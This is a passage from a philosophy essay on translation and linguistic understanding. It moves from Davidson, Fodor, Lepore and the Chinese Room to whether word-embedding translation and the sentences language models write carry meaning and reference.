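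2. Since we couldn't translate it, something else would have to show that it was a language. The usual suggestion is that its sentences organise the world or experience, or else fit it.
3. Only something with parts can be organised. A person can organise the things in a closet, but not the closet itself. If the speakers sort things that we also recognise, we have a basis for translating them.
4. For sentences to fit all the evidence there could ever be is simply for them to be true. So the alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
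5. Our best account of how we use the concept of truth is Convention T, which makes essential use of translation into a language we know. So we don't understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation.
6. So we can't make sense of an entirely different conceptual scheme.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which is surprising coming from Davidson. He relies on Tarski's version of Convention T, which mentions translation. Yet he gave this paper as a lecture in December 1973, when his own version no longer did. If we understand truth before we can translate anyone, as radical interpretation requires, it isn't obvious why we couldn't apply the concept of truth to a language we will never translate.

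Davidson could reply that an interpreter has to use a sentence of her own on the right side of every T-sentence, so if she can state an interpretive truth theory for a language, she has in effect translated it. This is correct, and it ties truth-conditional interpretation closely to translation. But it concerns only what she can state, and sentences might have truth conditions that she has no words for.

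Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail. One language may have a simple word for things that another language can't pick out, and we can say where the difficulty lies because we can translate most of what surrounds it. He denies only that such cases reveal a different conceptual scheme. When people's sentences differ from ours, as Maria's did when she saw the foam, we can attribute the difference to what they mean or to what they believe, and Davidson thinks no general principle forces us to choose one over the other. He also doesn't conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of there being several, we can't make sense of there being one either.

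The usual objection to Davidson's argument starts with an interpreter who has obvious limits. An eight-year-old girl hears her mother, a physicist, discussing quantum numbers with a colleague. Nothing in the girl's language translates what they say, but she would be wrong to infer that they weren't speaking a language or that nothing they said was true. We have no reason to think that translatability into our own language is a better test of either. The girl may study physics one day and become able to translate her mother's remarks, so in 1986 Thomas Nagel strengthened the objection by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine and so never could. A philosopher among them who followed Davidson would deny that anyone could have concepts that these people could not acquire, and we could be in the same position in relation to someone else.

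Davidson has a partial defence, because translation doesn't fail completely in either case. The girl understands most of what her mother says at breakfast, and Nagel's people could talk with us about the weather. The objection therefore doesn't show that an entirely untranslatable language makes sense. But it does show that much of what is true may be untranslatable for a given interpreter, and the defence gives no reason to expect the untranslatable part to be small.

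Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, which speakers of Saturnian can translate. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian. Davidson's question is fair when asked about a Saturnian, but it is much weaker if the girl has an older brother who is studying physics. She has talked with him all her life and has every reason to think that she understands him. When he tells her that their mother is right about the quantum numbers, she can reasonably believe it, although she couldn't say how things would have to be for their mother to be right.

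## Understanding as translation into a language of thought

The interpreters discussed so far all had to know either a translation manual or a truth theory for the language they were interpreting. Fodor and Schiffer deny that ordinary hearers need to know either. On their view, Massimo understands Italian because a mechanism in his head turns the sentences he hears into sentences of Mentalese. Lepore calls this view translationism.

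Translationists can agree that Massimo knows what "Sta nevicando" means, as long as he doesn't use this knowledge when he listens. So evidence that speakers know a great deal about meaning wouldn't refute them. To refute them, someone would have to show that this knowledge helps to produce understanding.

Johnson and Lepore explain in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* that Fodor describes conversation in the same way. When Maria speaks to Massimo, she starts with a sentence in her own Mentalese, which Fodor calls a message. Her mind turns it into Italian sounds, and Massimo's mind turns the sounds back into Mentalese, much as a computer program turns typed commands into machine code. They communicate if their translation mechanisms are similar enough for him to end up with the message she started with.

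### Harvey's belief box

Schiffer (1987) argued for this view with an imaginary man called Harvey, who understands English and thinks in Mentalese. Harvey has a "belief box". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the phrase stands for whatever role a Mentalese sentence has to play in someone's mind for that person to believe it. For example, the person reasons from the sentence and, given their desires, acts on it. The box isn't a place in Harvey's brain. If the Mentalese version of "It is snowing" is in his belief box, Harvey believes that it is snowing.

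Harvey's head also contains a translation manual from English to Mentalese. When someone near him says "It's snowing", the process goes roughly like this:

1. Harvey hears the words, and his mind forms a Mentalese name for the English sentence, which works like the sentence in quotation marks.
2. The manual pairs the English sentence with a Mentalese sentence that means the same. It does this entirely by the shapes and arrangement of the symbols.
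3. The mechanism builds a longer Mentalese sentence, which in English would be: The speaker, in uttering "It's snowing", said that it's snowing.
4. The longer sentence goes straight into Harvey's belief box.

The manual isn't among Harvey's beliefs, so he can't consult it or tell anyone what it contains. But he still forms a true belief about what the speaker said. Since the manual translates sentences using their words and constructions, he can do the same with sentences he has never heard. Many philosophers had thought that only knowledge of a semantic theory could explain this ability.

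In *Is meaning cognized?*, Balcarras (2023) defends a newer version, in which the mechanism produces a belief about the sentence instead of the speaker. When John hears "Goats eat cans", his belief box acquires the Mentalese for "'Goats eat cans' means that goats eat cans". This looks trivial in English, but a German speaker can learn something from the German translation, as we would expect from Church's test.

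"Sono stanca" is a problem for this mechanism, as it was for disquotation, because a plain translation would leave Massimo believing that Maria had said that he was tired. Balcarras suggests adding an earlier stage that replaces "I am tired" with "The speaker is tired", again based only on the sentence's form. This would give the right result, but it builds into the mechanism what a truth theory would state in an axiom about "I".

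Chomsky objects that understanding also involves seeing what follows from a sentence. English speakers can tell that if Tom chased Bill, then Tom followed Bill with a certain intention, and a translation into Mentalese doesn't obviously explain how they can tell. Balcarras answers that they know this because they know what chasing is. A German speaker who knows no English knows it too, so this knowledge can't depend on knowing a semantic theory for English.

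### Do the inner sentences need understanding?

Massimo couldn't understand "Sta nevicando" by translating it into Chinese unless he already understood Chinese. It seems that he must likewise understand the Mentalese sentence. If he does so by translating it into another inner language, he must understand that language too, and so on without end. But if he can understand Mentalese without translating it, we might wonder why he can't understand Italian the same way.

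Harman replies that people simply have their thoughts rather than understand them. Schiffer similarly says that understanding a language of thought is just thinking in it. It would be odd to say that Massimo is thinking that it is raining but doesn't understand his thought. At most, we might mean that he has a confused idea of what rain is.

This stops the regress, because a sentence in the belief box has no reader. Claire could read an English sentence in her book without understanding it, but she can't find a sentence in her own belief box and wonder what it means, because having it there already is believing something.

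Harman doesn't think a separate inner language is needed. In *Language, thought, and communication*, Harman (1975) proposes that people take a language like English into the system they think with, and he calls it implausible that they decode English into something else. On his proposal, Massimo thinks in Italian, and "Maria ha detto che sta nevicando" goes into his belief box. Lepore still counts this as translationism, because Massimo moves from what he hears to a belief about what Maria said without using any knowledge of meaning. Balcarras points out that the mechanism then does little more than go from the name of a sentence to the sentence itself, as if it were removing quotation marks.

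### What gives Mentalese its content

The reply about having thoughts doesn't explain why a Mentalese sentence is about snow. On the usual version of the theory, a belief gets its truth condition from the Mentalese sentence in the belief box. The translation mechanism can't supply this truth condition, because it only matches one string of symbols with another. If the Mentalese sentence had no content, Massimo would have translated "Sta nevicando" into a meaningless string.

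Fodor thinks that a semantic theory for Italian can't help either, because Italian words get their meaning from the thoughts that people express with them. He even wrote that "English has no semantics", meaning none except what it inherits from thought. He therefore looks to a theory of mental representation to explain what makes an inner symbol stand for one thing rather than another.

Fodor's own theory, from the late 1980s, explains the meaning of Mentalese words by what causes their use. Roughly, Massimo's Mentalese word for snow means snow because snow regularly causes him to use it. White foam in the street may sometimes cause him to use it too, but only because he takes the foam for snow. Foam wouldn't have this effect on him if snow didn't, but snow would still have it even if foam never did. Whether or not the theory is right, it relates a symbol directly to something in the world,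 so Fodor's account of thought is not translational, even though his account of understanding Italian is.

This is also why he was unimpressed by truth theories for natural languages. He had already put them on a par with translation in his 1975 reply to Lewis. Lepore grants that such theories don't explain where content comes from, and says nobody should expect a semanticist to explain it. But if hearers don't need to know the theory either, a semanticist has to say what it is for.

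### Massimo's missing reason

Lepore's answer is that knowledge of meaning gives hearers their reasons for believing what they do about what other people say. His argument against translationism goes roughly as follows:

1. Massimo hears Maria utter "Sta nevicando" and comes to believe that she said it was snowing.
2. If he understands Italian, he has a reason for this belief.
3. Only another belief, or some similar attitude, can be his reason.
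4. That other belief can be his reason only if it helps to cause the belief about what Maria said.
5. His belief that she uttered "Sta nevicando" isn't enough, because a tourist who knows no Italian could have it too. He needs a further belief about the sentence.
6. If translationism is right, he can understand Italian without any further belief about the sentence helping to cause his belief.
7. So translationism is wrong.

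To support the second premise, Lepore imagines a Massimo who has only the mechanism. He correctly tells people what Italians have said, but he has no idea why he believes it. If asked why, he can only answer that he just does, and that Maria did say "Sta nevicando". Someone who knew no Italian and happened to believe that Maria had said it was raining could give the same answer. Lepore compares this Massimo with a person who keeps doing terrible things and could never discover why, even with help. We wouldn't regard that person as fully an agent, and Lepore thinks we shouldn't regard this Massimo as understanding Italian.

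Lepore objects that the imagined Massimo has no reason at all. A reason would count even if Massimo couldn't state it or wasn't conscious of it.

The argument depends on its fourth premise, about causes, which is easy to overlook. Suppose Massimo's beliefs about Italian have no effect on what he takes Maria to have said. Then they could all be false. He could believe that "Sta nevicando" means that the soup is ready and still form the correct belief whenever she uttered it. Lepore doesn't think anyone like this could be competent in Italian. A translationist can agree, because competent speakers know which thoughts their words express and so won't have such strange beliefs. But she can still hold that their true beliefs about meaning play no part in listening. Lepore therefore has to insist that a belief can be Massimo's reason only if it has an effect, and he admits that this is controversial.

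### Whether reliability is enough

Translationists can reject the second premise by appealing to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the person knows that the process is reliable. Massimo's mechanism is very reliable, so his belief about what Maria said is justified, just as his belief that he has a headache is justified without resting on any other belief.

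Lepore replies that a reliable mechanism may give Massimo some kind of justification, but not a reason. He would have a reason if he knew that he was reliable. But Lepore thinks reliabilists can't use this point, because much of the appeal of their view is that it doesn't require people to know that they are reliable.

This reply seems too quick. Massimo has spoken Italian all his life, and people seldom tell him that he has misunderstood them. If someone asks how he knows what Maria said, he can answer, "She said it in Italian, and I speak Italian." This is a perfectly good answer, and it doesn't mention what any particular sentence means. Lepore could object that Massimo would have given the same answer if he had come to believe that Maria said it was raining. The answer explains why he trusts his beliefs about what Italians say, but it doesn't connect his belief about what Maria said with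 the sentence she used. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious that understanding requires a more specific reason.

Lepore takes the third premise from Davidson, who held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. Lepore says he knows no argument for the principle in general, and he accepts that experience can directly justify many beliefs about what we see and hear, but he thinks language is different. However, when Massimo listens to Maria, it doesn't seem to him that he is inferring anything. He seems to hear her say that it is snowing, much as he might see that it is snowing.

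Heck, in *Reason and Language*, agrees that we hear what people say and not just their words, but argues that our understanding depends on knowing what sentences mean. Heck imagines creatures who exchange messages by sound but aren't aware of the sounds. One of them decides to tell his wife that he loves her, his mouth makes a noise, and she becomes aware that he has told her so. To them, communication would be like telepathy. They could be unsure which of two things someone had said, but they would have no idea that a single sentence could mean both. They could never ask what "syzygy" means, or choose one word over another.

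We rely on words in a way that these creatures can't. Suppose John says "I bought a –oat", and you miss the first sound of the last word. From the conversation so far, you conclude he said he bought a goat. Then someone plays you a recording, and the word is clearly "coat". You now have reason to believe he said he bought a coat, even if you still think he meant to say "goat". Your belief about what he said depends on which sentence he uttered and on what that sentence means.

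Heck concludes that when a person understands an utterance, she consciously knows what the sentence means on that occasion. The knowledge is conscious in the sense that it is available to her as a reason, even if she isn't thinking about it. Similarly, someone can walk to the fridge because he wants a beer and believes there is one inside, even while thinking about something else.

Heck's argument is about how human beings understand each other. Heck accepts that the imagined creatures are possible and doesn't rule out saying that they use language. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that understanding a language always requires beliefs about what its sentences mean.

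It is also less damaging to Harvey than it may seem. The sentence that enters his belief box mentions both the speaker's words and what she said, so he is aware of both. If a recording showed that he had misheard, he could listen to the correct sentence, and his manual would give him a new belief. If his manual had no entry for "syzygy", he could notice the gap and ask. But he has no belief about the sentence's meaning from which his belief about the speaker could follow.

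### From mentioned sentences to sentences in use

A translationist could accept that Massimo needs a reason and propose that he knows his manual, instead of just having it in his head. Lepore's second argument is that knowing the manual doesn't help. This argument depends on what the manual pairs Italian sentences with.

Suppose the theory pairs Italian sentences with Mentalese sentences that it only mentions. Massimo then knows that "Sta nevicando" translates a certain string of Mentalese symbols. This is the kind of thing Claire learned from her book, and it gives him no reason to think that Maria said anything about snow. Repeating that nobody has to understand Mentalese doesn't help, because Lepore is asking what Massimo knows that enables him to understand Italian.

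The manual could instead pair Italian sentences with sentences in use. What Massimo knows would then be something like this:

- Anyone who assertively utters "Sta nevicando" says that it is snowing.

This would give him a reason for his belief about Maria. But Lepore argues that a manual of this kind already fixes the truth conditions of Italian sentences. We can fill in the steps for Maria's sentence:

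1. Anyone who assertively utters "Sta nevicando" says that it is snowing.
2. Someone who says that it is snowing says something true if and only if it is snowing.
3. So "Sta nevicando" is true if and only if it is snowing.

The argument uses the words "it is snowing" from the first line, rather than mentioning them, so it doesn't need the extra premise about English that we needed to get from the translation report to the truth report. A manual that provides a reason is therefore a semantic theory, or at least determines one.

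Lepore's own statement of this argument is more formal and less convincing. He treats the manual as a function and says it determines a truth theory if any two sentences it pairs with the same sentence have T-sentences with the same right side. "Nevica" and "Sta nevicando" can both mean that it is snowing, so they should share a right side. But an ordinary manual would meet this condition too, because it pairs the two sentences with a single translation. The condition leaves out the difference between mention and use, which was supposed to be what mattered.

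The argument also applies only if Massimo knows the manual, and Harvey doesn't know his. When Harvey hears a sentence, his mechanism puts a Mentalese sentence in his belief box, where it is in use, but he never believes a general rule connecting the two. Robert Matthews argued in 2003 that having such a mechanism amounts to knowing a semantic theory anyway, because the mechanism matches sentences with the meanings the theory assigns them. Balcarras replies that many theories assign the same meanings to whole sentences but differ in how they treat the words, and nobody could know all of them. The mechanism might not even have a separate state for each word in "Bears really do fly".

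Balcarras seems to be right about this. Even if a theorist can work out truth conditions by studying Harvey's mechanism, it doesn't follow that Harvey knows them.

### How much Massimo would have to know

Lepore acknowledges that he hasn't shown that knowledge of meaning is necessary for understanding. Even if a manual determines truth conditions, someone could know the manual without knowing the truth conditions, just as someone can know how to multiply without knowing whether 8,051 is prime. He also hasn't ruled out that knowledge of some mechanism unrelated to meaning would be enough for understanding.

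Lepore also hasn't shown that hearers need to know a whole semantic theory. By his own account, Massimo's belief is justified if Massimo believes only that Maria assertively uttered "Sta nevicando" and that "Sta nevicando" means that it is snowing. Massimo doesn't also have to know that "neve" applies to something if and only if it is snow. Lepore says that showing hearers need the whole theory would take a further argument, which he leaves for another occasion.

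Balcarras's version of translationism can give Massimo these two beliefs. The mechanism produces the belief that "Sta nevicando" means that it is snowing. Massimo also believes that Maria uttered the sentence, so he can conclude that she said it was snowing. He then has the kind of reason Lepore asks for, although he knows neither a manual nor a truth theory. Schiffer couldn't have accepted this, because he denied that hearers first form a belief about what the sentence means and then rely on it. Lepore's argument therefore seems to work against Schiffer's version without refuting translationism in general.

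Lepore could ask what reason Massimo has for his belief about the meaning of the sentence. Balcarras concedes that his account doesn't explain, or try to explain, what makes such beliefs rational or justified. But he points out that the same is true of the rival view, on which hearers tacitly work out what each sentence means from a semantic theory stored in their heads. For example, Harris, in *Semantics without semantic content*, takes semantics to be the study of a database that belongs to a specialised language system and that the rest of the mind can't consult. If Massimo has such a database, he can't give its axioms as his reasons, just as Harvey can't give the rules of his manual.

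Balcarras also offers some evidence against a stored theory. A theory of English assigns a meaning to "snake next to him" just as it does to a whole sentence. If people understood sentences by drawing on the theory, he argues, they should grasp the phrase just as easily. Yet most people have trouble saying what it means, or what "of" and "the" mean. A translation mechanism could accept only whole sentences, so it doesn't predict that phrases will be easy to understand. The argument is weaker for words like "snake", which most people can explain without first thinking of a sentence. A defender of the stored theory could also say that the language system passes on only its results for whole sentences. Balcarras replies that this adds a mechanism very much like his and makes the theory unnecessary.

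Another kind of evidence comes from how people learn and lose words. In 1981 Gareth Evans suggested using it to find out which of several theories that give the same results for every sentence a speaker has in her head. If an injury took away a speaker's understanding of every sentence with "brucia" in it and left the rest of her Italian intact, she probably had a separate state for that word. This would count against a mechanism that stored each sentence whole. But it wouldn't show whether the state had been an axiom about burning things or a rule that paired "brucia" with a word of Mentalese, since she would lose the same sentences either way.

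## Whether a machine that maps symbols to symbols understands them

Schiffer's Harvey is imaginary, but by the early 1970s programmers had built machines that worked a little like him. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU took typed English commands about coloured blocks on a simulated table. When someone typed "Pick up a big red block", SHRDLU turned the sentence into program code and ran it, and a simulated arm lifted a block. According to procedural semantics, people understand sentences in roughly this way, and the meaning of a sentence is a procedure, such as a search for a big red block. A hearer compiles the sentence into the procedure, much as a compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can carry out, and may then run it. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird defended this as a theory of human understanding in 1977.

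Fodor answered a year later in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother*. He pointed out that compiling is translating. It turns an English sentence into machine code but leaves open what the code means. On one reading, the code is about the machine, and a typical instruction moves a number from one place in memory to another. But the English sentence wasn't about memory, so that reading makes the translation wrong. If the code is about blocks instead, procedural semantics doesn't explain what makes it so.

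Fodor imagined a program that simulates the Six Day War and another that simulates a game of chess, which by an unlikely accident compile into the same code. The machines running them go through the same internal states, though only one simulation is about a war. This example is close to Lewis's objection to Fodor's own theory, an objection Fodor had called uninteresting. His positions were consistent, because he didn't think translation explained the content of Mentalese either.

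Johnson-Laird replied that Fodor had left out what happens when a program runs. A procedure can include steps that use a camera or move an arm, and these connect it with real blocks. This is a good reply to the charge that compiled code leads only to more code, although it doesn't help SHRDLU, whose blocks existed only as data in its memory. But if "block" means whatever passes a robot's test for blocks, then a painted cardboard box that passes is a block, and even a robot with a camera can't be wrong about it. Fodor made a similar complaint, that procedural semantics confused what a word means with how people check whether it applies.

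### The room and the dictionary

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that make sense to a Chinese speaker. He does everything a computer running the program would do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

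Some critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man inside it doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and still understand nothing. Others suggested putting the room inside a robot with cameras. Searle answered that the signals from the cameras would reach him as more meaningless symbols. This second answer is too quick, because certain symbols would still come from snow even if he couldn't tell that they did, and on a theory like Fodor's that kind of cause gives a symbol its content.

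In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related point about dictionaries. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will go from one string of characters to another without end. Harnad allowed that a codebreaker might manage it, as scholars have with ancient languages, because she already has a first language and knows the sorts of things people write about, but someone with no first language couldn't begin. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) compares this with the apparent position of a model trained only on text.

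The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks understanding always consists in mapping one system of symbols to another that we already understand. These mappings have to stop somewhere, and he thinks they stop with a system that we understand just by being used to it, because we know how its parts relate to one another. The same holds for perception, since a person has access to snow only through signals in her brain, which he also counts as symbols. On his view, her words and the results of her perception form one large network, and the relations within it are all the semantics she needs.

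That may be a fair description of what goes on in Massimo's head. But a reader of the coded dictionary for "bill" and "invoice" could get thoroughly used to K1 and K2 without learning that K2 has to do with debts. Rapaport could reply that the reader's network is too small and has no perceptual symbols. This is plausible, but perceptual symbols seem to help because things like bills and snow cause them, which is a relation to the world rather than one within the network.

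### Learning to translate without examples

Harnad's codebreaker needs a first language and some knowledge of the world. Computers have since learned to translate words without either. They start from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record how words occur in text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes a simple kind, where one number in the list for "dog" is how often "dog" occurs near "bark". Later methods train a small neural network to predict missing words and take the numbers from its weights. With both methods, words that occur near similar words get similar lists. We can picture the words as points in a space where "summer" is close to "hot".

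A computer can do this separately for Spanish and English, using unrelated texts. The two sets of points have different coordinates but roughly the same shape, presumably because people write about many of the same things in both languages. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used the similarity to translate words without a single example of a correct translation. Their method has three main steps:

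1. Search for a linear map, roughly a rotation, that makes the Spanish points look like the English ones. A second network learns to tell the two sets apart, and the program adjusts the map until this network often gets it wrong.
2. Pair words that now lie close together, and treat the pairs as a rough dictionary.
3. Calculate the rotation that best fits the dictionary.

The method scored up to 83.3% on a test of Spanish–English word translation, about as well as methods trained on known translations. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, reported better results without the second network. They first matched the overall spread of the two sets of points, then repeatedly improved the match.

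It is surprising that shape alone can be enough, and with very few words it may not be. Suppose English had only the words "hot", "cold", "summer" and "winter", and Italian had only "caldo", "freddo", "estate" and "inverno". The distances between the points are as follows (four points on a flat page can have exactly these distances):

| Distance | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | hot–summer, cold–winter | caldo–estate, freddo–inverno |
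| 5 | hot–cold | caldo–freddo |
| 7 | hot–winter, cold–summer | caldo–inverno, freddo–estate |
| 8 | summer–winter | estate–inverno |

There are 24 ways to pair the four Italian words with the four English ones. A program that knows neither language looks for a pairing that keeps every distance the same. Only "estate" and "inverno" are 8 apart in Italian, and only "summer" and "winter" are 8 apart in English, so the program matches the first two words with the second two. If "estate" goes with "summer", then "caldo", which is 3 away from "estate", has to go with "hot", and the result is the correct dictionary. But if "estate" goes with "winter", then "caldo" goes with "cold", "freddo" with "hot" and "inverno" with "summer", and all six distances match just as well. The distances rule out the other 22 pairings but don't show which of these two is correct.

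Checking whether the translations are true might not expose the wrong dictionary. "D'estate fa caldo" means that it is hot in summer. The wrong dictionary translates it as "It is cold in winter", which is also true. A change to one word makes up for a change to another, as with Quine's proxy functions.

A fifth word can break the tie. If "beach" is much closer to "summer" than to "winter", and "spiaggia" is much closer to "estate" than to "inverno", only the correct pairing preserves all the distances. Real vocabularies have thousands of words, so a perfect symmetry among them is very unlikely.

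### Translating between models

Researchers have recently done the same with text embeddings, which are vectors for whole passages. Search engines use them to find documents on a given topic. Two embedding models usually give the same passage quite different vectors, so the vectors cannot be compared directly.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, a program that learns to translate vectors from one model's space to another's. For each pair of models, they gave it one model's vectors for a million passages and the other's for a million different passages. The program maps both sets into a shared space and out again. Training penalises the program if a round trip changes a vector, or if translation changes how similar the passages are to each other.

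They then translated the vectors of 8,192 passages at a time and checked whether the closest vector in the other space belonged to the same passage. When the two models had different underlying networks, it did 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Without translation, the figure was 0%. Some pairs of models built on the same type of network scored 100% even without translation, so vec2vec's perfect scores for those pairs are little evidence that it translates well.

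The method could also fail badly. After training on web queries and answers from Wikipedia, vec2vec still did well on most tests with tweets, but for some pairs of models it got only 1% of medical records right. In another test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the models but only 1% with 10,000. Training was so unstable that the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

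In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) reports accuracy as good as or better than vec2vec's with a much simpler method. Dar divides the passages in each space into clusters and records how similar the clusters are to one another. A program then looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. This is the puzzle about "hot" and "caldo" on a larger scale. The program uses the paired clusters to match the other vectors and find a linear map between the spaces, then refines the map. Dar conjectures that the similarities are enough to determine one correct pairing. In practice the matching often takes several attempts, so Dar repeats it and combines the results. The method needs about 60,000 vectors, compared with 2 million for vec2vec, and runs on an ordinary processor.

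Jha and colleagues also fed translated vectors to a program that reconstructs text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o classified the reconstructions as revealing information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails. An attacker who stole only the vectors could therefore learn what some of the emails were about, if she could read English.

These results support the objection that someone can know a translation without knowing the meaning. A program can now write Claire's book without knowing either language and without any contact with what the words are about. The program depends on people who had such contact, since they wrote the texts. But even a perfect dictionary from Italian to English wouldn't let the program look at a street and determine whether "Sta nevicando" was true.

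### Whether a model's sentences can be true

Language models do more than pair expressions. They write sentences, and people act on them. If a chatbot writes "It is snowing in Turin", the sentence certainly seems to be true if and only if it is snowing in Turin. We can turn the translation objection into an argument that it isn't:

1. A language model learns only how expressions relate to other expressions.
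2. These relations don't settle what the expressions are about, or when a sentence is true.
3. The sentences that a model writes have truth conditions only if something the model has learned settles them.
4. So the sentences that a model writes have no truth conditions.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller come close to accepting the whole argument. In a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, they imagine two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk very well, but when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what weapon she could make from some sticks, it has no idea what to suggest.

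The octopus fails partly because it has seen so little text. Current chatbots are trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks, and they answer the islander's question sensibly, so the story underestimates what a system can learn to do from text. But a sensible answer doesn't settle whether the word "bear" in it refers to bears.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also accept the conclusion, and argue that what models lack is intentions. They imagine a woman, Sita, who sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes that she means that. Even so, most people would say that what Sita said was false, because of what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. "Boot" means footwear in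 Canada and can mean part of a car in Britain, and a speaker's intentions determine which convention she is following. The intentions needn't be conscious, since it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal causes her to say "bat".

On their view, a chatbot that writes "a bat is a mammal" has said nothing true or false. The reader supplies the meaning, as she might if an ant's trail in the sand looked like an English sentence. She can still gain knowledge this way, because the interpretation that makes best sense of the answer is often correct.

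Their case against a model's having intentions is weaker than their case about Sita. They claim that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only when the word enters the network. As Grindrod explains, the transformers behind current models then adjust each word's vector to reflect the surrounding words, so "bat" can get one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. They also argue that a system trained to predict text could at most intend to predict text. Millière and Buckner reject this sort of inference, because the goal of training doesn't fully describe what the trained system does.

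Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue more generally that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. But the same is true of any pattern of activity in a brain, so this argument doesn't yet explain the difference between a model and Sita.

### Names and their histories

Externalists deny that what a model has learned must settle what its words refer to. They follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that reference can depend on a word's history. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. But when she repeats this false claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen apply the same reasoning to models, which also get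 the names they use from people.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also apply externalism to systems that are much less like speakers. In their example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, and she wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her credit. When she looks inside the network, she finds only long calculations. The same network with different training could have predicted people's politics or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the program's history, since its designers trained it to agree with human credit assessors. On their view, a system can refer to whatever was the main cause of the information it received in training, even if it has no intentions.

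Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this fails for common names. If most of the text that a model has read about people called Muhammad is about the boxer, then a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. An example in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests a reply. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the message is about the one who filled in the form that the name came from, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of him. In the same way, a name in a chatbot's answer can get its reference from the user's question rather than the training data.

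Kripke himself required speakers to intend to use a name as others do, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Steffen Koch answers that a model's design can replace this intention, since its makers built it to continue patterns of human use. The essay about the two Samuels denies that training preserves reference in this way. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, a count that has nothing to do with what the philosophers meant. It still holds that a model's sentences can be true because its designers meant it to produce true sentences, just as a thermostat can display a truth. The essay bases its description of training partly on ChatGPT's answers about itself, which are weak evidence of how ChatGPT works.

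### A name that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with the easier case of a photocopier. A photocopy of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. So a machine can produce meaningful sentences without having learned anything about what they mean, which is a good reason to reject the third premise of the argument.

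But models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names, and turns the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, so it must mean something. Its words inherit their meanings from earlier uses, and the program preserves the grammar that joins them. A program that chose words at random might also produce the sentence by a fluke, but they think it would then be meaningless. A language model usually writes text that people can understand, and this is not a fluke, because it would write gibberish if its developers trained it on gibberish.

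Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language called English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers wrote exactly the texts we do, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same sentences as one trained on ours. They conclude that models respond only to the statistics of text, not to whether anyone can understand it.

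The example does support the premise that relations between expressions don't determine their meanings. But an externalist would expect a model trained on English\* to write sentences of English\*, just as a photocopier can copy texts in either language. It also isn't clear that two communities in the same world could write identical texts. If "snow" meant rain in English\*, its speakers would presumably use the word in different places. The texts could match only if all the differences in meaning cancelled out, as they did when "caldo" was paired with "cold" and "estate" with "winter".

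New names are a harder problem for Lederman and Mahowald's account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference if nobody had used it for him before. A model can also draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

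Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could give the new names their reference. They find a problem at each stage:

- *Human feedback in training.* Models that have had none also write text that seems meaningful.
- *The makers' intentions.* One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's text meant anything. This also counts against the comparison with a thermostat.
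- *The user's intentions.* A random process could produce the same prompt, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- *The reader's intentions.* Cappelen and Dever favour interpretations that give the interpreter the most knowledge. But if a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, we could learn about the weather from it, and its croak still wouldn't be an English word.

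Their own suggestion is that models may have intentions after all, if we can best explain their behaviour by supposing so.

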